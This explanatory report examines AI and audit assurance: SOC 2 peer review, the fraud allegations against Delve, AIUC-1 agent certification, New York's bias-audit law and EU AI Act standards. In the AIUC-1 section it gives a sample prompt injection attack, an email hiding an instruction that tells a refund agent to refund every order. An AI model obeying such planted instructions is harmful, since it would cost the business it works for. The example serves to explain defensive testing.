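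In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that checking a single file is often not enough. Under the new procedure, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the reviewer asks how the firm uses outside software and whether its timetables are reasonable. If the answers are worrying, the reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners. The reviewer then compares them with each other and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not respond to each client's own risks. In that case the reviewer will probably class the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning that the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review its completed work.

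A reviewer who picks five files at random will usually catch a firm that copies most of its reports. If the firm uses one template for 60 per cent of its clients, the chance that at least two of the five files share the template is 91 per cent. If it uses the template for only 20 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

The comparison will also become less informative if firms start to prepare for it, as Goodhart's law predicts. A language model can reword one report five hundred times for very little money. Copied sample sizes are harder to explain away than copied sentences, but software could vary those too. The question about timetables may be the stronger part of the new procedure, because rewording a report doesn't change a nine-hour timetable.

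From 1 June the AICPA planned to contact the people leading peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. In some cases a specialist also checks the reviewer's conclusions. These measures don't cover people who sign reports without a licence or without enrolling in peer review. Pawlicki points out that these people are breaking state law, so the matter falls to state authorities.

### The allegations against Delve

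Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which sells software for getting through SOC 2 and similar assessments. The company quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. In December 2025 an unknown sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, warning that a public spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports and claiming that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver, who worked for one of those customers, published an analysis of the files the following March.

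The files included 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for a clumsy sentence about scanning devices and found it in 493. The more serious evidence comes from the 259 Type 2 reports, which should record what an accountant found at each company. According to DeepDelver, the tests and conclusions were the same in all of them. Every report stated that the client had had no security incidents, had made no significant change to people or roles, and had lost no customers. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word each time.

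If each company had a 95 per cent chance of losing no customers during the period, which is generous for a start-up, the chance that 259 unconnected companies would all lose none would be about one in 590,000. Each company also said it had insurance against cyber attacks. An accountant can check this by asking to see the policy, but the reports stated that nobody could test it because there had been no attacks.

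DeepDelver also found files that already contained the auditor's verdict, although the client had not yet supplied a signature or a description of its business. The article alleges that Delve gave clients minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that accounting firms approved the prepared text without independent checks.

Anyone with the files can repeat the word searches. But Kaushik had told customers that the spreadsheet linked to drafts, and the conclusions in a draft might be placeholders for an accountant to replace. The searches cannot show what the accountants did before they signed. A reader who wants to know that has to trust DeepDelver's anonymous, angry account or compare the signed reports with the accountants' working papers.

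Delve rejects the allegations. The Tech reported that on 3 April its founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign" that mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Inc. reported that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. In a statement that Infinity Compliance reproduced, the company also said "We have never signed an audit report" and explained that independent auditors are responsible for the final decision. This responds to the charge that Delve acted as the auditor, but it does not explain why a draft would contain the auditor's findings.

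Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits. Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is not an admission of fraud.

While the allegations were still in dispute, Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. Inc. named Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the customers moving to rivals. The AI software company LiteLLM chose a competing tool and said it would find its own independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

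### Why nobody needed to lie for this to go unnoticed

If DeepDelver is right, somebody committed fraud by inventing evidence. Ordinary conditions would have hidden it. A supplier wants the report because a customer requires it, so it prefers a faster one. The vendor competes on price and speed, and Delve lowered its offer to DeepDelver's employer from $15,000 to $6,000 once the employer mentioned a rival. The accountant wants the next referral. The customer's purchasing department needs a document for its files, and a thin report meets that requirement as well as a thorough one.

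Even a client who noticed had reasons to stay quiet. DeepDelver's employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. Delve's software later used those policies to answer a customer's security questionnaire, and the answers included a 200-hour penetration test (a planned attempt to break into the company's systems) that never happened. "We kept our mouths shut," DeepDelver writes. The customers who asked for evidence were a better check than the audit. When some of them asked to see the test report, the company lost several deals.

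Confidentiality also helped to hide the similarities. SOC 2 reports contain diagrams and other details that an attacker could use, so suppliers have good reason not to publish them. As a result, few outsiders hold enough reports from one accounting firm to compare them. DeepDelver could make the comparison only because of a leak. The AICPA's new procedure lets peer reviewers do the same on a smaller scale.

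### What AIUC-1 tests

A SOC 2 examination of an AI company might establish who can change an agent's instructions and whether the company logs the agent's actions, but it would not normally test whether a stranger can talk the agent into doing something harmful. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1 to cover that risk. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. AIUC argued that companies hesitate to use AI agents because they don't know which to trust or who will be accountable when something goes wrong.

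AIUC-1 groups its requirements under security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. It draws on existing frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, AIUC-1 assessors also attack the product. If an online shop has an agent that answers emails and issues refunds, a tester might try a prompt injection attack by sending an email with a hidden instruction to refund every order from that address. Other tests might check whether the agent invents a returns policy or gives medical advice.

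Nearly everything public about these tests comes from companies that sell them or have passed them. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm certified in August, announced that its agent system went through more than 900 technical tests. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, describes thousands of scenarios based on real incidents and says testers return at least quarterly. In a podcast episode called *AIUC-1*, representatives of AIUC and Schellman described a 100-page report and quarterly updates to the standard.

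KPMG did not announce how many of the 900 tests its system passed. Even a system that passed them all could still fail later, because an agent can respond differently to the same message on different days. If an agent passes 900 independent tests, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 300 messages of that kind. An agent that received 10,000 such messages a day could still fail about 33 times. The actual number might be far lower, because real customers seldom attack an agent as hard as testers do. It might also be higher if an attacker repeatedly uses a trick that the testers did not think of.

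Quarterly testing is a clear improvement on an annual report. If a fault appears at a random time, the next quarterly test is on average about six and a half weeks away, compared with six months for an annual one. But a developer can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon, long before the next test.

### The insurer's stake

AIUC sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Like the boiler insurers, it has a reason to test honestly if it pays for the failures. After AIUC raised $40 million in 2026, the consultant Mark Neely made an extreme version of this argument in *AIUC $40m*, writing that "the premium becomes the audit" because nobody can use an agent that nobody will insure (Neely, 2026).

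Whether AIUC has a financial reason to refuse a doubtful agent depends on how much of the loss it would bear. Suppose the agent has a 5 per cent chance of causing an insured loss of $1 million. If AIUC bore the whole loss, it could expect to lose $50,000 by certifying the agent. If other insurers had taken on 90 per cent of the risk, its expected loss would be only $5,000. If certification brought in $30,000, AIUC would have a reason to refuse in the first case and to accept in the second. A certificate issued without an insurance policy exposes AIUC to no insured loss, although it can still damage AIUC's reputation.

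These policies are also hard to price because the record of AI losses is short. The same podcast included a discussion of the insurance market Lloyd's of London and "synthetic loss data", presumably simulated losses that fill the gap. The premium for an AI agent is still largely an educated guess, and the policy covers only harm for which somebody can make a claim.

### The AICPA joins in

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product. They claim it is the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The product is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

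Accountants already offer "SOC 2+" reports, which add other frameworks to SOC 2, such as American rules on health data. SOC 2 and AIUC-1 also complement each other, because an agent needs both strict control over which employees can change its instructions and resistance to attacks that override them, for example through a customer's email.

The partnership gives AIUC-1 a large advantage over any rival, because buyers already ask for SOC 2 and accountants already sell it. AIUC has also recruited buyers directly. Its consortium had more than 250 security leaders from large companies, according to KPMG's announcement, up from the 60 or more that Schellman mentioned when it became the first authorised auditor. Such people often decide which certificates a supplier must have. AIUC-1 could therefore become the norm before anyone has checked whether certified agents fail less often than similar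 uncertified ones.

### What the new design inherits

AIUC-1's technical tests address the template problem well. An accountant can paste the same paragraph about board meetings into 259 reports, but 900 test results should contain the agent's own responses, and two different agents will rarely respond identically. Someone could still fabricate the results, but that would be riskier than copying a conclusion about an event that never happened, because a buyer's engineer could repeat a few of the tests.

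The services sold around AIUC-1 resemble those that grew up around SOC 2. Credo AI, a software vendor, has built AIUC-1 into its compliance product. The Trust Builders' sales page, *AIUC-1, independent AI agent certification*, calls the standard "the AI equivalent of SOC 2" and offers policies that AI drafts and experts review, as well as help during the audit. Such services can be honest, but they will compete on speed if buyers only ask whether a certificate exists.

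The first companies to earn the AIUC-1 certificate already use it in their advertising. KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms to earn it, and Fieldguide was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work. BlackLine announced in November 2026 that it was the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG's list of certified companies also includes Lovable, which left Delve after the allegations. This suggests that many of the same suppliers will need both reports, though it is no evidence against Lovable's certificate. Customers who never opened a SOC 2 report are unlikely to read a 100-page report about an agent.

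AIUC-1 also concentrates power in one company. AIUC writes the standard, sells the certification and the insurance, and licenses the assessors. Assessors therefore need AIUC's goodwill to do any AIUC-1 work, which makes them more dependent than SOC 2 accountants, who may need a software vendor's goodwill to get clients. AIUC could improve assessments by removing careless assessors, but assessors who think the standard itself is weak have a strong reason not to say so. More assessors are joining, including the accounting firm Sensiba (2026), and competition between them could lower prices, make assessments less rigorous, or both.

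Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" when commenting on the White House's accord with AI companies. Avani Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do so, but the question applies to her own business too. For the joint product, part of the answer is peer review, which the accountant who signs the SOC 2 report must undergo. Peer reviewers know how to judge a sample of access records but have far less experience of judging whether 900 attacks on a language model were the right ones.

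The security specialist Zeltser expects AIUC-1 to take several cycles to settle, as auditors compete and buyers become more careful. SOC 2's history suggests that auditors will start competing before buyers become more careful.

### New criteria for SOC 2

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. In October 2026 it proposed merging overlapping criteria, dropping unnecessary ones and adding "points of focus" on AI, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). The new points cover subjects such as model monitoring, prompt manipulation, the management of training data and data poisoning (deliberately corrupting the examples a model learns from). Points of focus have traditionally been prompts for the company and the accountant to consider, and a company need not satisfy each one. The new points should make it harder for an AI company to complete an examination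 that never mentions its models, but they do not require 900 tests or any other specific number.

In November the AICPA published *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026), a separate proposal on how companies describe their systems. A stricter description could be useful after Delve, because a buyer learns very little about a company from a paragraph that fits 493 of them.

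Neither proposal changes who chooses or pays the accountant. According to *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) by Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, the AICPA's standards board has drafted stronger rules on evidence and risk assessment for all examinations of this kind. These rules might do more than either proposal to reduce hurried work, but the board had not issued a final version by late August.

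Comments on the October proposal close on 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms could adopt them earlier. If AIUC keeps to its quarterly schedule, it will update AIUC-1 four or five times between the AICPA's proposal and that December date.

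## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The law and its rules also prescribe what the auditor must calculate. By contrast, no law requires suppliers to have a SOC 2 report, and those that do show it to customers in confidence. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

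### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to jobs based in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an auditor has examined it within the past year, a summary of the audit is public, and candidates have received notice, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The employer does not have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires one, as may happen with a disabled applicant. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

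A tool counts if it uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's rule, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two shops rent the same hiring software. The first gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 30 per cent and references 30 per cent, so the law covers it. The second gives the score 33 per cent, the interview 34 per cent and references 33 per cent. It needs no audit, although the score matters nearly as much. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

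*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on the 46 public comments on the final draft and interviews with 17 practitioners and experts. (Groves also led the later interviews in *Going pro?*) Civil society groups frequently asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

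### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The auditor repeats this for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the median unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds.

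American regulators have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8, such as the women's ratio of 0.75, as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others. Illinois has gone further and, since January 2026, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

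### What the number leaves out

The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not disability, age, religion or pregnancy. They also don't measure accuracy or whether the tool predicts job performance. If a tool chose the 40 ablest men and 40 random women from equal numbers of applicants, its ratio would be a perfect 1, even though it passed over many able women for weaker ones. An applicant also can't tell whether a human recruiter would treat her better, because nobody has to publish the recruiter's ratio.

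Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, since a ratio based on a handful of people means little. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, auditors omitted 20 per cent of the ratios under this rule, most of them for Indigenous groups.

Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all such applicants belonged to one group. Suppose 50 applicants did not give their sex, in addition to the 100 men and 100 women above. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 30 ÷ 150, or 0.20, and their ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.50. If the tool instead selected all 50, the women's rate would be 80 ÷ 150, or 0.53. Women would then be the most-selected group, with a ratio of 1, and the men's ratio would be 0.40 ÷ 0.53, or 0.75.

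On this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits that gave the necessary figures could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent. Race or sex data was missing for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

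In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed.

| Employers | Number checked | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
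| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample was mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send after receiving an application.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, though these numbers suggest widespread non-compliance, especially as ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* cites studies in which about 75 per cent of large companies used such tools. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or paid for one and withheld it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null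 compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports published by early November 2024. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 had one.

The two teams' results differ mostly because one counted ratios and the other counted audits. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios (2.3 per cent) were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of audits. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the rest, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one.

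### Why an employer might hide a bad result

Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. If they are right, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is. Wright and colleagues could not prove this, but they learned of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups.

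At $1,500 a day, the penalty for one continuing violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 1 per cent chance of paying that much would expect to lose about $5,500 by hiding a bad audit. If publishing the audit raised its chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case by 2 percentage points, the expected cost would be $100,000. The law therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to withhold them, or to give the software's score less weight in hiring decisions until the law no longer applies.

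The one merit of the second course is that employers who rely less on a biased score do less harm with it. But an employer may change only its description of its hiring process, and no auditor would check whether the process itself had changed.

### What auditors had to work with

The law places duties on employers, but the vendors that build the tools often hold the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that vendors were among the biggest obstacles to compliance. Others said confidentiality agreements had blocked access. Some clients did not collect data on ethnicity or sex and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. The rules forbid auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said some still inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half were men and half were women because that is roughly the national split.

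The choice of data matters as much as the formula. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law lets auditors leave out particular time periods, as long as the public summary discloses the choice.

When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead, as 16 per cent of the reports did. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. With enough invented applicants, such an audit will show ratios close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

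The rule was not precise enough to ensure that auditors calculated impact ratios the same way. The ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. But 54 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The law also left open who could be an auditor. Auditors must have no financial stake in the outcome, but no body accredits them or sets standards for their work. Some employers used another department of their own company. Interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor could advise the client on fixing a tool and still be independent. Here, too, the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

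### How one calculation became the audit

An auditor could study how recruiters use a tool, test it on disabled applicants, or check whether its scores predict good work, but a client that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for this extra work. Some published reports go beyond the minimum and assess how the company governs its software, but nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the groups that the law names. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how the auditing firm Eticas adapted its broader method to the law's narrower demands when it built software to automate the required tests.

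Companies then advertise the narrow result as a broad one. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

The four-fifths rule also became an unofficial pass mark. Auditors in nine of the interviews called it a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. Under Goodhart's law, one would expect trouble here, since an employer can reach 0.8 by choosing a convenient sample or threshold without treating anyone more fairly.

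### One breach or seventeen

Enforcement depended on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software screened them can't complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had also checked. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), they found 17 potential cases of non-compliance, where the department had found one.

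The word "potential" is important because the state's auditors faced the same uncertainty about scope as the students. Still, two public bodies looked at the same companies and reached very different counts. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

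The department agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

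These steps could make it riskier to hide a covered tool. They would not help applicants to the second shop, which gives the score 33 per cent of the weight and so falls outside the law.

### The case for a narrow law

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, the human resources association, that the law was "absolutely toothless". Several auditors were kinder, and one called it the "first pancake", meaning a first attempt that usually turns out badly but has to come before better ones.

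Before the law, employers had no duty to publish anything about how these tools treated different groups. By late 2024, at least 11 organisations had audited tools from 22 vendors. A narrow calculation is also easy to require, and employers can't easily refuse it by claiming that nobody knows how to do it. Some auditors said their work had started wider discussions of AI inside client companies. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That reduces algorithmic bias but may not reduce discrimination, because the recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software.

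The strongest part of this defence is that outsiders can inspect the published audits. Hundreds of Delve's SOC 2 reports could be compared only after a leak. Gerchick and colleagues compared the public bias audits and noticed that different employers had posted identical results for what seemed to be the same tools. This is not necessarily misconduct, because the law lets employers pool their data. But readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer named on the report.

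Both research teams want a central public collection of audits. Wright and colleagues would also define covered tools by their output, so the law would apply to any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a covered tool. Under those rules, an inspector could establish a breach by finding a scoring tool in use without a registered audit.

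## Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

New York City wrote the impact ratio into its own rules, but the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, leaves most such detail to private standards bodies. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate for a hiring tool.

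A provider can work out for itself how to comply with the Act or follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Following one is voluntary but gives the provider a legal advantage, so the committee that writes the standard has some of the influence of a legislature.

### From request to presumption

The Commission first sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the AI standards, and experts join it through their national standards body. The committee then puts the draft out for public comment in a stage called the enquiry, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text. Commission officials compare the finished standard with the Act. If they are satisfied, the Commission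 cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

Under Article 40 of the Act, a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it has been cited in the Official Journal of the European Union. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and the presumption covers only those requirements.

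The EU has made product law this way since 1985, when it began limiting legislation to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to standards.

### One provider, two routes

Suppose a company with 40 employees wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. If it follows harmonised standards, its engineers work through them clause by clause, carry out the checks and file the results. The company then assesses its own system, declares that it complies with the Act and starts selling. The Act allows this self-assessment for hiring software whether or not the company follows harmonised standards.

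If the company proves compliance without following a harmonised standard, it must decide what each requirement means for ranking applicants, choose its own tests and explain why the results are good enough. The finished file therefore looks much like a safety case. The reasoning may be better than anything in a standard, but an authority can reject it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

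The figures below are invented to illustrate the difference.

| | Using standards | Proving compliance independently |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing the evidence | €100,000 | €160,000 |
| Chance that an authority challenges the system | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the provider loses the challenge | 5% | 25% |
| Cost of losing, including repairs to the system | €2 million | €2 million |
| Expected cost of a challenge | €10,000 | €50,000 |
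| Total expected cost | €110,000 | €210,000 |

With these numbers, a provider that preferred its own method would expect to pay €100,000 more for it, even if the method protected applicants better. A cited standard has this advantage before anyone has used it, whereas in the introduction's model of lock-in a framework had to attract users before it gained an advantage over a better rival.

A company that makes biometric systems, such as face recognition, can avoid an outside assessment only if it applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Some product laws also let manufacturers assess themselves if they have followed harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI to use that option only if they have also applied standards, or the Commission's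 substitute, for all the Act's technical requirements. Standards remain voluntary for these companies, but those that use neither standards nor the substitute must hire an outside assessor.

### More than a year late

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final. A presentation published by the Council of the European Union gives the original deadline as April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. Later that year the Commission issued a new request with a later deadline.

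In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortcut, which they called exceptional and temporary. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, they could publish it without the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. The aim was to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki.

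EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the harmonised standards. Its draft was called prEN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The citation took effect 41 months after the first request.

A provider that follows EN 18286 can presume that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for developing, documenting and monitoring AI, satisfies Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", but the Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, and those on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still to come when CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286. Because the standard covers procedures, it gives the hiring company no presumption that its software is accurate, that its data is suitable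 or that recruiters can oversee the software properly. The company has to make its own case on those subjects until the Commission cites standards for them.

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the first citation. The Digital Omnibus, adopted that July, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
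| AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators gave the late standards as a reason for delaying the law, along with the late appointment of national authorities. The standards are voluntary, and providers could in principle have complied without them, but the EU treated them as necessary, so delays in a private committee helped to delay the law.

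The new dates also give providers a reason to launch products before the rules apply and then avoid changing them significantly. If the hiring company starts selling its software in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until the company significantly changes the design. This spares companies from rebuilding products they launched lawfully. But if a company finds a better way to rank applicants in 2029, it may have to prove that the whole system complies before it can sell the improvement. Boeing had a similar reason to keep the 737's older cockpit. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

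### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, available since December 2023, would have saved years of drafting and let certified companies reuse their work. European bodies often adopt international standards, and the Commission prefers them where they fit.

adamleonsmith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the European Commission's AI Office had indicated by May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. The Commission later explained that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects disabled applicants may pose little risk to its vendor's sales but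 a serious risk to the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to consider the people its AI affects, but the organisation can weigh their interests against its own objectives.

Britain's national standards body, BSI (2026), compared what Article 17 requires with what the older standards offer. Some of the gaps are as follows.

| Required by Article 17 | In ISO 9001 | In ISO/IEC 42001 |
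|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | No | No |
| Procedures for managing data | No | Only as controls that a firm selects |
| Monitoring of AI systems after sale | No | Only a review of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No |

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a provider leave out controls, so certification to it would be a poor basis for presuming that the provider had met its legal duties, which it cannot leave out.

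Because the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a company that sells in Europe and elsewhere may now maintain two overlapping management systems. BSI presents EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement. The rejection also shows that an early lead need not decide which framework wins. ISO/IEC 42001 already had well-known adopters and certifiers, but the Commission could still reject it because the Commission alone decides which standards to cite.

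### Who writes the rules

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do the real rule-making under the Act. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell questioned in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) whether technical committees should decide questions of fundamental rights.

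The hiring tool in the New York example illustrates this problem. Its impact ratio for women was 0.75, so it would fail a European standard that required at least 0.8 but pass one that required 0.7. Engineers can't determine how much inequality the law should tolerate by measuring the ratio. A committee could avoid the question by telling each provider to set and justify its own limit, but then the provider would gain a presumption of conformity for following the procedure with a limit it had chosen itself.

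The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. These demands are sensible for a boiler plate. When the standard covers fairness, they make it harder for a committee to avoid political choices, because the more precisely it writes the test, the more of those choices it makes itself.

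In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

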